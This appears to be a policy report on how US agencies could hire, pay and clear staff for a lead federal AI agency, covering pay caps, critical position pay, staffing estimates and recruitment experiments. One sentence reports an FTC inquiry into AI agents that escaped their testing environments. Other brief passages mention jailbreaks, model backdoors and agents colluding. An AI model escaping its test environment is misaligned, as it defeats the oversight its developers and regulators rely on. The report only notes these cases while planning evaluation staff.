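# Hiring authorities, pay scales and security clearances in choosing a lead AI agency

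## What a lead AI agency would be, and the rules that decide whom it can hire

In the US government, a lead agency is the department or agency with the main responsibility for a task that several share. For a national AI effort, it would hold the budget, direct the staff, and answer to the president and Congress for the result. The United States has no such agency for AI. Several departments divide the work, and anyone who wanted to combine it would have to choose among four kinds of institution: the Defense Department, which the administration now calls the Department of War; the Energy Department's national laboratories; the intelligence agencies; and civilian bodies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency.

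Each possible home for a lead AI agency has its own personnel law, which determines whom the agency may appoint, how quickly, at what salary and after what background check. A president does not change that law by naming a lead agency. Presidential orders normally end with clauses that preserve the powers Congress has given each department and make new spending depend on money Congress has approved. A new lead agency would therefore start with its existing hiring powers, at least until Congress gave it others. Mahmood (2026) argues in *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, a brief from the administration-friendly America First Policy Institute, that pay caps, slow hiring and divestment rules (which can require officials to sell shares that conflict with their duties) leave the government unable to compete with industry for AI talent.

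### Testing companies' models, or building AI

"Lead" could mean either of two jobs, and they have little in common day to day.

One possible job for a lead AI agency is to test and oversee the models that companies build. An office within NIST, CAISSI (formerly CAISI, and before that the US AI Safety Institute), already does some of the testing. According to NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the office makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign systems, recently GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai.

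Oversight takes more than that, because an overseer must be able to require cooperation. President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directed agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The same section rules out reading it as authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance. An agency that led on testing today would therefore depend largely on developers' consent.

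The other job is to build frontier AI, meaning systems as capable as the best that companies have, inside the government or under its direction. No public directive asks for this. The closest language is in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed three days after the June order. It tells national security agencies to adapt commercial or open-source AI, and lets them develop their own where security or the mission makes a commercial product unsuitable. (The memorandum also promised a classified annex, so the public text may not be the whole policy.)

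The Energy Department comes closer to building AI itself through the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched in November 2025. The order compares the mission to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition (Federal Register, 2025). The mission is meant to train foundation models on federal scientific data and create AI agents that test hypotheses and automate research. This is a serious model-training program, but it aims at scientific discovery rather than a general-purpose rival to the companies' systems.

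An agency that tests AI models needs people who can find out what a model will do under pressure, and specialists who can judge whether its advice on a subject such as pathogens is dangerous. An agency that builds models needs people who have trained very large ones, and most of those people work for a handful of companies. Hiring rules that are adequate for a testing agency could therefore fail badly for a building agency.

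### The four candidate homes

In the Defense Department, the natural starting point is the Chief Digital and AI Office, which leads the department's adoption of AI. Its standing slipped in August 2025, when Deputy Secretary Feinberg moved it from his direct supervision to that of the under secretary for research and engineering. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* calls the move "an effective demotion" and quotes Jack Shanahan, a retired general who ran a predecessor office, as saying the ranks would read it as "This isn't a priority." The stated reason was to bring AI research and deployment closer together, and the office may yet gain from that. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), a recent law also directs the secretary to set up a team for AI model assessment and oversight, with standards for performance, testing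 and security. The team will cover only AI that the department itself develops or buys.

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California serves here as the example of the Energy Department's 17 laboratories. It is one of three that work on nuclear weapons, and it has one of the government's largest supercomputers. The laboratories were the first to host frontier models in classified settings, according to Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide from the summer of 2026. Horizon runs fellowships that place technical staff in federal offices, so it has an interest in drawing people to all of these agencies, but its guide is the most detailed one available. Horizon considers the laboratories a plausible home for model evaluation if CAISI's role shrinks. In mid-2025, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, also named the Energy Department, along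 with the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, as places that could evaluate AI's chemical, biological and nuclear risks.

Among the intelligence agencies, the obvious candidate is the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects classified and military networks. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, but its work and personnel rules are those of an intelligence agency, so for staffing questions it belongs in the same category as the CIA. Its AI Security Center already works with CAISI on evaluations. Horizon notes that OpenAI and others have objected to having an intelligence agency evaluate commercial models and want a civilian agency to do it.

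CAISSI is the clearest civilian candidate because of its existing agreements and its contacts in the companies, but there are others. The Treasury had little to do with AI policy until the spring of 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials responsible for the banks. Within weeks, the Treasury was among the most active departments. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), in the Department of Homeland Security, also has large duties, but it lost about a third of its staff in a year.

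### Who holds the AI portfolio in December 2026

No single official holds all of it. Under the June order, which the Federal Register (2026) lists as Executive Order 14409, the Treasury, the NSA and CISA jointly develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out or assist cyberattacks. The NSA's director then decides which models count as "covered frontier models". NIST is only consulted, and the Energy Department has no task. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reported that the order never mentions CAISSI by the name it had then, and that the office had been told to take down an announcement of new testing agreements while the White House worked on the text. Commerce declined to explain the omission.

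NSPM-11 covers the government's own use of AI for defense and intelligence. It replaced the previous administration's memorandum on the subject and has four headings: adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. It directs agencies to buy the best models quickly and from several vendors, ensure that no supplier can switch off or secretly alter a system the military depends on, and keep commanders and agency heads answerable for lawful use. Most of the tasks go to the Defense Department, the director of national intelligence, the NSA and the Energy Department, which is to apply the Genesis Mission to national security. The memorandum assigns no tasks to the Commerce Department. It also directs agencies to use their existing special hiring and pay authorities, and calls for a reserve of outside AI experts.

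Neither document put anyone in overall charge. On October 4, 2026, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the federal AI effort and chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it. ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead* (2026), an Associated Press story, lists three other members: Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who directs the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets and oversees most federal personnel rules. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) adds Vice President Vance and Treasury Secretary Bessent. The group answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House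 AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026), which relays a Wall Street Journal story. The report is therefore due in the first half of February 2027, depending on when the count began.

The Force is not really a lead agency. Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, describes a body with "no statutory authority, no budget and no place in government". It therefore has no posts of its own to fill, and the people who do its work presumably stay on some agency's payroll and under that agency's rules. Its members do bring powers from their other posts. Ferguson's commission, for instance, is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that escaped their testing environments. By mid-October the Force had told AI companies to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*), and Gold (2026), in *The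 national intelligence chief steering AI*, found that it was concentrating on what it could make companies do under existing law.

The arrangement appears to stand as of early December. Congress has not named a lead agency either, though proposals there would create a regulator inside Commerce. Since June, responsibility has drifted toward the intelligence agencies. The NSA's director decides which models count, and the director of national intelligence chairs the coordinating group. The leading players changed within six months, as Horizon's guide warned they could.

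A change in terminology makes all of this harder to search for. On September 29 Trump signed an order that makes "Super Intelligence", or "SI", the government's preferred term for AI in official documents, as Compton (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*. CAISSI's page therefore refers to AI systems and developers as "SI systems" and "SI developers". The order leaves existing legal definitions of AI unchanged for now, according to Dickey in *AI by any other name?*, so a hiring law that Congress wrote for "artificial intelligence" keeps its meaning.

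### Pay, appointment, clearance and employer

Two schedules set most federal salaries. The General Schedule (GS) covers most white-collar civil servants. It has 15 grades of ten steps each, and pay includes an addition that varies with the local labor market. The grade is set by the job, not the person, so a manager cannot simply raise an offer to match a rival employer's. Someone with a new doctorate usually enters at grade 11 or 12. The Executive Schedule (EX) sets the pay of senior appointees in five levels, with cabinet secretaries at level I. Congress also uses these levels to cap other federal pay. A GS salary, including the local addition, cannot exceed level IV, however scarce the skill. Congress has made exceptions for particular agencies and posts, and these account for much of the difference between the possible homes for a lead AI agency.

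How an agency fills a job depends on whether the job is in the competitive service or the excepted service. In the competitive service, the agency advertises the job, assesses and ranks the applicants, gives preference to eligible veterans, and chooses from the top-ranked candidates. NIST fills most of its jobs this way. The excepted service consists of jobs that a law or rule exempts from that process, including the civilian staff of the NSA and the CIA. An agency has more freedom over whom it picks for these jobs, but some rules still apply, often including some form of veterans' preference. An excepted-service employee who later wants a competitive-service job may have to compete for it like an outside applicant.

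Direct-hire authority speeds up hiring within the competitive service. The agency must still give public notice, but it may then appoint any qualified applicant without ranking the applicants or applying veterans' preference. The authority does not raise the salary the agency can offer, which is easy to miss when officials announce "special hiring authorities" for AI.

A security clearance is a separate, formal decision that a person may see classified information up to a given level: Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, according to how much damage a leak could do. Intelligence about especially sensitive sources and methods is kept in compartments that require further approval, and TS/SCI means a Top Secret clearance with that access. The Energy Department has its own system for nuclear weapons information, in which a Q clearance roughly equals Top Secret and an L clearance Secret. People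 can't apply for a clearance on their own; an agency or a contractor has to sponsor them for a job that needs one. The sponsor then waits for a background investigation, which the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) runs in most cases. The NSA requires TS/SCI of all its staff. CAISI leads unclassified evaluations, so it can in principle put some new recruits to work without that wait.

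All the rules on pay and appointment, including those of the General Schedule and the competitive service, apply only to federal employees, whom a federal official appoints and supervises. Nearly everyone at Livermore works for a contractor. The Energy Department owns the laboratory, but a private company operates it under contract, hires the scientists and sets their salaries within limits that the department approves. A scientist who needs weapons information still needs a Q clearance. Federal rules also reserve certain decisions for government officials, so a Livermore scientist could run every test on a new model and write up the results, but an official would still have to decide what the government did about them.

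## Estimating which people the effort needs and what they earn now

Testing AI models and building them require different people, so the term "AI talent" is too broad for planning. *Building AI Surge Capacity*, a November 2025 study by the think tank Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), examines how the government could bring in outside experts during an emergency. It describes eight categories of what it calls AI security talent, based on the work people do.

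Two of the eight categories relate most directly to testing. Model evaluators and red-teamers design tests of what a model can do, attack it to find weaknesses, and trace a harmful output back to its cause. Foundational researchers study why models behave as they do and how to control them. The other categories are narrower and include people who remove hidden backdoors from a model or determine whether someone has tampered with its training data.

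LawAI also listed the specialists needed in each of seven imagined crises, including the theft of a model with strong biological-design abilities and the sabotage of an AI system that guards the power grid. Evaluators and red-teamers are on all seven lists, foundational researchers are on six, four other categories are on four each, and governance specialists are on one. Application-layer security, which includes defense against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards), is on none, even though one of the crises begins with a jailbreak. The scenarios are emergencies, so the tally is only a rough guide to permanent staffing, but it is a good reason to make evaluators the largest group in a testing body.

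The typology leaves out biologists, chemists and other subject experts because LawAI expected them to come from elsewhere on the response team, but they matter to a permanent agency. LawAI's interviewees stressed that people with world-class skill in both AI and another such field are extremely rare, and that specialists from two fields usually need longer than a crisis lasts to develop a shared technical language. A permanent agency has that time if it hires both kinds of specialists early.

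The typology also wasn't meant for building a frontier model, which takes at least four other skills:

- Training specialists decide how to design a model and run the long computations that produce it.
- Infrastructure engineers keep very large numbers of chips working together while that happens.
- Data specialists collect, clean and create the material the model learns from.
- Security engineers protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy and run. (LawAI's summary omits this last group, but its appendix adds it as a ninth category.)

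### Staffing plans for 100 and 1,000 people

This section estimates how many people with these skills would be needed under two hypothetical plans. A testing body would have 12 months to hire 100 technical staff, and a development project would have the same time to hire 1,000. The numbers for each specialty are assumptions. Those for the testing body draw on LawAI's scenarios, while those for the development project assign most posts to people who build, run and protect models.

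| Specialty | Main work | Testing body | Development project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model evaluation and red-teaming | Testing abilities, finding weaknesses, tracing failures | 35 | 80 |
| Foundational research and safety engineering | Understanding and controlling model behavior | 10 | 80 |
| Multi-agent safety | Studying how AI agents collude or fail together | 5 | 20 |
| Engineering and hardware monitoring | Watching running models and shutting them down | 5 | 50 |
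| Adversarial defense | Removing backdoors, resisting attacks | 5 | 30 |
| Application-layer security | Blocking jailbreaks and misuse | 5 | 30 |
| Data integrity and forensics | Detecting contaminated data and tracing its origin | 5 | 30 |
| Systems safety and risk governance | Checking models against standards, writing safety cases | 5 | 20 |
| Subject expertise | Biology, chemistry, nuclear science, cyber operations | 20 | 60 |
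| Security engineering | Protecting weights and data centers | 5 | 100 |
| Model training | Designing and training models | 0 | 200 |
| Computing infrastructure | Running the chips and the software that links them | 0 | 200 |
| Training data | Collecting, cleaning and creating data | 0 | 100 |
| **Total** | | **100** | **1,000** |

Neither total includes the lawyers, recruiters, contracting officers and administrators that an agency also needs.

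Even the 100 people the testing body needs is a lot by government standards. CAISI, which one of LawAI's interviewees called the government's leading group on AI assessments, had slightly more than 20 staff in November 2025, about a fifth as many. In 2024 the Department of Homeland Security recruited roughly 50 people for a new AI Corps, half of what the testing plan requires, and some have since resigned or accepted the Trump administration's offer of deferred resignation. To fill its posts on time, the testing body would have to hire about two people a week for a year, and the development project would have to hire 19 a week.

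The companies are much bigger. Anthropic had 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, according to the prospectus for its stock offering (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). OpenAI had roughly 4,000 in 2025 (Fortune, 2026). Both figures include sales and office staff, so they overstate the number of people who could fill a technical post. The development project's 1,000 people would equal about a fifth of Anthropic's workforce. That is probably enough for a serious attempt at building a model, but it would be a small team for matching companies that also have years of experience and working infrastructure.

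For testing, the most relevant pool is smaller. According to LawAI, the frontier companies employ "hundreds of researchers" on alignment, safety and security, and many of them are foreign nationals. A federal body that wanted 100 such people would need a sizable share of the field, so it would also have to look in universities, nonprofit research groups and the Energy Department's laboratories. One interviewee thought the laboratories had more expertise than people generally realize. Some good candidates would be easy to miss because, as LawAI notes, standard government filters screen for advanced degrees or long résumés, and independent researchers sometimes have only a bachelor's degree.

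Nobody has reliable figures on the people the effort needs or what they earn now. LawAI found no comprehensive list of cleared AI security specialists, even inside the government, and companies are reluctant to say how many experts they have and in which fields.

### What they earn in 2025 and 2026

AI companies usually pay a salary, perhaps a bonus, and equity, meaning shares or rights to shares. Equity normally vests, meaning the employee comes to own it in stages, often over four years. Someone who leaves early generally gives up whatever has not vested. A company whose value is rising fast can therefore keep its staff with shares it granted years ago, because those shares are now worth more than anyone expected.

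The clearest breakdown comes from the accounts of OpenAI's British subsidiary. Ingham (2026), in *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*, reported that the subsidiary employed an average of 110 people in 2025, close to the size of the testing body. Wages and salaries came to £87.3 million, or about £794,000 a person, and share awards came to £168 million, or about £1.5 million a person. Share awards made up nearly two-thirds of total staff costs, which rose from £60.7 million in 2024 to £258 million in 2025. The accounts don't list bonuses separately, but British companies normally count cash bonuses as wages. The averages cover sales and marketing staff as well as researchers.

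OpenAI's stock-based pay came to $1.5 million per employee in 2025, excluding salary, according to a Wall Street Journal figure cited by Fortune. Anthropic spent $1.7 billion on employee compensation in the third quarter of 2026. Kabir (2026), in *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*, put this at $106,920 per employee a month, which would be about $1.28 million over a year. The true average was somewhat higher if Anthropic was still adding staff during the quarter, because the monthly figure appears to be based on the 5,300 employees it had at the end.

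These figures are all averages, and a few very large awards can pull an average far above what most people receive. The equity figures are also accounting charges, which depend on a company's valuation and on when it records an award. A typical engineer probably earns a good deal less than $1.28 million. But the averages are too high to be explained by extravagant pay for a handful of stars and normal pay for everyone else.

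Top frontier researchers can earn seven or even eight figures a year, LawAI found, while federal ceilings keep salaries to six figures. No agency needs to plan around headline-making offers like the one Kabir mentions, a Meta package reportedly worth more than $1 billion for a researcher who left after a year.

Outside the frontier companies, pay trends are uneven. Walker, in *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees*, cites data from Carta, which administers share ownership for startups. Measured in shares, the average package for someone joining a startup was half as large in 2025 as in 2022, but compensation for AI and machine-learning engineers had risen more than 30% in 12 months. At that rate, a federal salary that matched the market on the day Congress approved it would be nearly a quarter below the market a year later.

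Walker also reports that OpenAI dropped the cliff, the usual startup rule that employees who leave within a year receive no shares, so its new employees begin to accumulate equity sooner. He adds that OpenAI's shares are far easier to turn into cash than those of an ordinary startup, and he doubts that most startups will copy the policy. Engineers at ordinary startups may hold shares that never become worth anything, which makes those engineers easier for a government recruiter to approach.

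At Anthropic's average rate, 100 testers would cost about $128 million a year and 1,000 developers about $1.28 billion. LawAI argues that keeping hundreds of specialists at competitive salaries would be prohibitively expensive for federal budgets, and probably impossible under existing pay ceilings. The argument about pay ceilings is stronger than the one about budgets. The development payroll would cost less in a year than Anthropic spent on its employees in three months, so a president and Congress who considered AI a national priority could find the money. But they could not pay it out as federal salaries without changing the law. The government also has no shares to offer, so even a generous salary would leave out the larger part of what many of these people now receive.

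### How far mission can replace money

Some specialists already work for much less than they could earn. Nonprofits such as METR, which tests models for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may be untrustworthy, tend to attract people with a public-interest ethos and lower pay expectations, according to LawAI. A testing body could reasonably hope to recruit such people, but there are few of them, and many already do this work. If the government hired most of them, it would weaken the independent evaluators that the public also relies on.

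The companies appeal to mission too. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that many of its employees joined for its safety mission and that some might leave if they felt the company was not living up to it, as Nolan reported. This is good evidence that the motive is real, since a company has no obvious reason to invent a risk that worries investors. A federal recruiter who talks about safety will therefore often be talking to people who believe they are already working on it and who earn several times what the government would pay them.

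Which agency leads the effort could matter as much as its purpose. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung, Kahn and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 524 researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. The researchers overwhelmingly opposed colleagues' working on lethal autonomous weapons but were much less opposed to other military uses, such as logistics. They placed little trust in national militaries to develop AI in the public interest. *"Cool Projects" or "Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?"* (Aiken, Kagan and Page, 2020) surveyed 160 AI professionals in the United States. Nearly four in ten felt positive about working on projects funded by the Defense Department, about as many were neutral, and roughly a quarter felt negative.

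These surveys predate ChatGPT and the legal fight between Anthropic and the Department of War, which Nolan lists among the risks in the company's prospectus. Opinion may have hardened, or people may have become more willing to help as AI came to look like a security problem. The older results suggest that the kind of work matters. A researcher who would never work on weapons might be quite willing to test models for the same department. Even people who answer a survey favorably may not accept a job.

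### Field experiments on pay and applicants

People often worry that high public salaries attract people who want the money and put off those who care about the work. Economists have tested this by varying what real job advertisements offered, though never for jobs like these.

Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi (2013), in *Strengthening State Capabilities*, studied a Mexican government program that was hiring community development agents for poor municipalities. They randomly assigned recruitment sites to advertise the same job at either 3,750 or 5,000 pesos a month. The higher salary drew applicants who scored better on intelligence tests and had earned more in their previous jobs, and who were no less interested in public service. It also raised the share who accepted an offer by about 15 percentage points. The economists estimated a labor-supply elasticity of around 2, meaning a 1% rise in pay increased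 the number of people willing to take the job by about 2%. Applicants were much less likely to accept jobs that were farther away, and higher pay partly made up for unattractive locations.

*Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?* (Ashraf, Bandiera, Davenport and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment in Zambia's national drive to hire community health workers. Recruiters varied the message on their posters but not the pay. In some districts the posters emphasized promotion within the health service, and in others service to the community. The career message attracted some applicants who cared less about helping others, but mostly among the less able, whom the selection panels tended to reject. The people hired under the career message were more able than those hired under the service message and just as public-spirited. They visited 29% more households, and child malnutrition in their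 areas fell by 25% relative to the other areas. All the recruits had the same job and prospects once hired, so the difference came from who had applied.

Deserranno (2019) found the opposite danger in Uganda. *Financial Incentives as Signals* studies the recruitment of village health promoters, a new position with uncertain earnings. Different villages heard different figures, all true, from the low, middle or high part of the range of promoters' expected earnings. Higher figures attracted more applicants and made posts more likely to be filled. But people also took them as a sign that the job did less good for the community, and those who most wanted to help, who also tended to stay longer in the job and perform better, were less likely to apply.

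The sizes of these effects do not carry over to a federal AI agency. The Mexican experiment compared two salaries a third apart, both close to what applicants might earn elsewhere. A federal offer might be worth a tenth of a frontier researcher's current pay, and an elasticity measured in the first situation is almost no guide to the second. The Mexican applicants also differed from frontier researchers in education, alternatives and reasons for wanting the job.

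The Zambian result may generalize best, because it depends on how an employer selects people. An agency can advertise ambition and prestige without filling up with careerists if its hiring panel can tell strong applicants from weak ones, but the same advertisement could do harm if the panel can't. LawAI warns that many federal hiring managers lack the technical knowledge to evaluate AI specialists, so an agency can't assume its panel has this ability. The Ugandan effect is most likely in a new agency, where applicants have to guess what the work will be like. Even there, a federal salary well below the market would hardly look lucrative to an AI researcher.

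A sense of mission could probably fill many of the testing body's 100 posts, especially if the agency paid enough that recruits did not have to give up a home or plans for a family. It is much less likely to fill 1,000 posts. The development project needs hundreds of training and infrastructure specialists whose present employers offer similar work, more computing power and large equity awards. Some would come out of patriotism or curiosity, but nothing in the surveys or experiments supports counting on hundreds.

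### Three imagined recruits

A, B and C are invented people whose circumstances put different rules to the test.

Recruit A is a senior researcher at a frontier AI company and a US citizen. They earn $500,000 in salary and about $1 million in stock a year, and would give up $4 million of unvested shares by leaving now. They used cannabis until last year in California, where it is legal under state law but not federal law. They would fit the development project's training team or could lead research at the testing body.

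The testing body most needs people like Recruit B, a safety researcher who was born in China and is a permanent resident of the United States, but not a citizen. B designs evaluations at a nonprofit, earns a good salary with no stock, and would take a modest pay cut to do the same work for the government.

Recruit C is a US citizen who finished a bachelor's degree in computer science two years ago and now keeps training systems running at an AI startup. C earns $180,000, has shares of doubtful value, and has no strong views about working for the government. The development project would need dozens of infrastructure engineers like C.

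## What each agency may pay its own employees

In February 2026 NIST advertised for a "member of technical staff" to assess frontier models at CAISI. FreshGovJobs' copy of the notice, *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment* (2026), lists a salary of $121,785 to $197,200 a year. The lower figure is the General Schedule's starting salary for grade 13 in Washington, and the higher is the schedule's cap.

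### How a federal salary adds up

A GS salary starts from a national table of grades and steps. The step depends mostly on years of service, although an agency may start an unusually well-qualified recruit above step 1. The agency then adds locality pay, which in 2026 ranges from 17.06% to 46.34% across 58 areas, according to OPM's *January 2026 Pay Schedules* (2026). The rate is 33.94% in Washington and highest in the San Francisco Bay Area.

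The cap, set at level IV of the Executive Schedule, is applied last. OPM's *Salary Table No. 2026-EX* lists the five levels for 2026 as $253,100 (level I), $228,000 (II), $209,600 (III), $197,200 (IV) and $184,900 (V). Most of the special pay powers described below are also capped at one of these levels.

In Washington, grade 15 starts at $169,279 and reaches the cap at step 6, according to OPM's *Salary Table 2026-DCB*. FEDweek's *Salary Table 2026-SF* shows that in San Francisco, where CAISSI has its other office, grade 15 reaches the cap at step 3 and grade 14 at step 9. Without the cap, the top step of grade 15 there would pay about $240,000. Because of the cap, a section head with decades of service can earn the same as a long-serving subordinate one grade below, which personnel specialists call pay compression.

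The cap also rises slowly. It was $195,200 in a CAISI job notice from December 2025 (NIST, 2025) and only $2,000, or 1%, higher in the February notice, while startups' pay for AI engineers was climbing far faster. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, many people who join AI companies straight from a doctorate receive total pay of twice the federal cap.

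A separate limit applies to an employee's total pay in a calendar year, including bonuses, awards and incentives. For most staff it is level I, or $253,100. According to OPM's *Aggregate Limitation on Pay*, the agency must still pay the full salary of an employee who exceeds the limit, but it holds back the excess from other payments until the start of the next year. If paying the excess then would exceed the new year's limit, the employee waits again. Someone who leaves the government receives the whole balance after 30 days. Student loan repayments don't count toward the limit, which could matter to a young engineer.

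Senior executives and a small group of senior specialists have higher limits. The specialists hold "senior-level" or "scientific and professional" posts, which suit an agency's leading researchers. They get no locality pay, but their salaries can reach $228,000, and their total pay can reach the vice president's official salary of $292,300. Both limits apply only if OPM has certified the agency's performance appraisal system; otherwise, the salary limit is $209,600.

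### Special rates, incentives and awards

Agencies already have several ways to pay technical staff more, as OPM reminded them in a December 2025 memo, *Human Resources Flexibilities for Recruiting and Retaining Information Technology, Cyber, Artificial Intelligence* (Hinton, 2025). They can use most of these without OPM's approval, but they need it for special rates and critical position pay.

Special rates, under 5 U.S.C. 5305, are higher pay scales for occupations or places where the government has trouble hiring. Any number of posts can have them, but no special rate can exceed level IV of the Executive Schedule, which is $197,200. Because they only help employees reach that cap sooner, they are most useful for junior staff. OPM (2000) studied the government's shortage of information technology workers and found the worst problems at the entry-level grades.

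At senior grades, the cap has limited more special rates over time. OPM's *Capped Special Rates in 2011* lists 89 pay-table steps where the cap held down the special rate, and its *Capped Special Rates in 2021* lists 435. In a recent use of special pay powers outside technology, Trump directed OPM to give certain law enforcement officers about 2.8% on top of the general 1% raise for 2026.

Under 5 U.S.C. 5753, agencies can pay recruitment incentives, which are bonuses for new employees who promise to stay for a set time. The ordinary maximum is 25% of a year's salary for each year of promised service, up to four years. An agency with a critical need can waive that maximum and offer up to 50% for each year, but the total still may not exceed one year's salary. A recruit can therefore earn a full year's salary as a bonus in two years instead of four.

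Until February 2026, OPM had to approve each waiver. Government Executive (2025) reported that OPM had granted only 15 recruitment waivers, at six agencies, since requests began in 2008. OPM's *Recruitment and Relocation Incentive Waivers*, a rule in force since February 13, 2026, lets agencies approve waivers themselves. PolicyRisk's *Uncle Sam Loosens Purse Strings* (2025), a summary of the rule, adds that an agency may approve a waiver for a whole group of similar jobs, and that an employee who quits early must usually repay the unearned part of the incentive. A group waiver would save a lot of paperwork for a testing body hiring 35 evaluators at once.

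The yearly limit on total pay makes the incentive less attractive at senior levels. Suppose CAISSI hired someone at $197,200 and promised a full year's salary as an incentive for two years of service. The recruit could receive only $55,900 of the incentive each year before reaching the $253,100 limit. At the end of two years, the government would still owe them $85,400. They would eventually get the money, but companies usually pay signing bonuses much sooner.

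Performance awards are smaller. An agency can give an employee up to $10,000 on its own authority and up to $25,000 with OPM's approval, according to Mahmood. *$25,000 bonuses for top-performing feds?* (Newhouse, 2026) reports that OPM made the larger awards easier to approve in September 2026, after recently limiting the share of civil servants who can receive the top two performance ratings. A $25,000 award may please someone who has already joined, but it is too small and too uncertain to attract a frontier researcher.

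### Critical position pay

The most powerful general authority is critical position pay, under 5 U.S.C. 5377. It allows a salary above the normal ceilings for a post that requires an extremely high level of expertise and is critical to an important mission. The agency may pay only the extra amount needed to recruit or keep an exceptionally well-qualified person. OPM approves the posts after consulting the White House budget office, and there may be no more than 800 across the government at a time.

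Agencies have barely used critical position pay authority. In 2025, OPM had authorized it for 65 posts at 15 agencies, but only nine of those agencies used it, for a total of 25 people, according to OPM's *Critical Position Pay Authority* (2026), the rule that rewrote the program in August.

OPM had proposed the new rule on April 24, 2026. It received one substantive comment, adopted the proposal without change, and put it into effect on August 26. Previously, critical pay was normally capped at level II. An agency had to show "exceptional circumstances" to reach level I, and the president had to approve anything higher. Agencies can now request up to level I ($253,100) under the ordinary standard, and OPM's director can approve more. The rule sets no upper limit on what the director may approve, but the agency has to justify the figure with market data.

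This change probably matters more to a lead AI agency than any special power that belongs to one department. Critical pay isn't limited to particular fields. *Final Regulations for Critical Position Pay Authority* (Kupor, 2026), a guidance document on the new rule, names advanced research leaders and senior cyber executives among the suitable candidates and urges agencies to make full use of the authority. A civilian testing body could therefore ask to pay its best researchers more than $253,100 without waiting for Congress.

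It could not do this for everyone. The 800-post limit is in the statute, so OPM can't raise it. The development project's 1,000 specialists would exceed that limit even if every other agency gave up its share, and the one commenter on the proposal warned that easier approval might use up the posts faster. Most of the specialists would not qualify, since the law reserves critical pay for exceptional people in posts that need extreme expertise.

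Critical pay is also less secure than an ordinary federal salary. OPM and the agency review it every year, and if the agency has warned the employee that the rate is temporary, it can later cut or end the extra pay, and the employee has no right to appeal. The employee gets no locality pay. Because critical pay counts as salary, someone paid at level I has already reached the usual yearly pay limit, so any bonus would have to be paid later.

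### The $400,000 posts

The highest figure so far comes from the White House's *Approving Critical Position Pay Authority for National Security Investment Workforce*, a memorandum that Trump signed on May 29, 2026. It allows salaries of up to $400,000 for up to 400 posts in "investment programs related to national security". The posts are for investment, engineering, financial and legal professionals who can expand supplies of critical minerals, advanced materials and other strategic goods, not for scarce technical experts in general.

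In *Critical Pay, Critical Talent, and Critical Minerals* (2026), Kupor names the Department of War, the Commerce Department, the Development Finance Corporation and the Export-Import Bank as likely users of the program, which he describes as a way to bring in people with dealmaking experience. Bloomberg Government's *White House to Woo Wall Street Dealmakers With $400,000 Jobs* (2026) points out that the top salary equals the president's.

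Neither the White House nor OPM appears to have added AI posts to the 400 since May. The memorandum mentions "advanced technologies", so an agency might win approval for an engineer who assesses a government investment in a chip factory. The agency would have a much harder time arguing that the memorandum covers someone who tests models for dangerous abilities.

The memorandum still affects AI hiring in two ways. First, it shows that this administration will pay $400,000 for expertise it considers urgent. Kupor says no earlier administration had sought and obtained a president's approval for pay above level I. Second, its 400 posts count toward the limit of 800. With the 65 that OPM had already authorized in 2025, that would leave about 335 for every other purpose. The testing body's 100 posts would fit within that number, but OPM would have to give one small agency nearly a third of them.

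OPM estimates that paying 300 to 400 people the full $400,000 would cost $44.1 million to $58.8 million a year more than paying them at level I. Paying all 100 testers $400,000 each would cost $40 million a year in salaries, less than a third of the cost at Anthropic's average.

### What each agency can do on its own

NIST has replaced the GS grades with broader pay bands. The notice for the CAISSI job covered bands IV and V. Band IV required a year of experience at the grade 12 level, and band V required a year at the grade 14 level. FreshGovJobs' *Applied AI Program Coordinator & Strategic Analyst* (2026) lists another NIST job at $121,785 to $187,093, which appears to be the range for band IV alone. That range matches the pay for grades 13 and 14 in Washington.

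A band that wide lets a manager pay a good 25-year-old engineer a salary that might take many years to reach by climbing GS steps. But band V is capped at the same $197,200, so NIST's system helps mainly with people whose market salary is below that. To pay anyone more, NIST has to ask OPM for critical pay.

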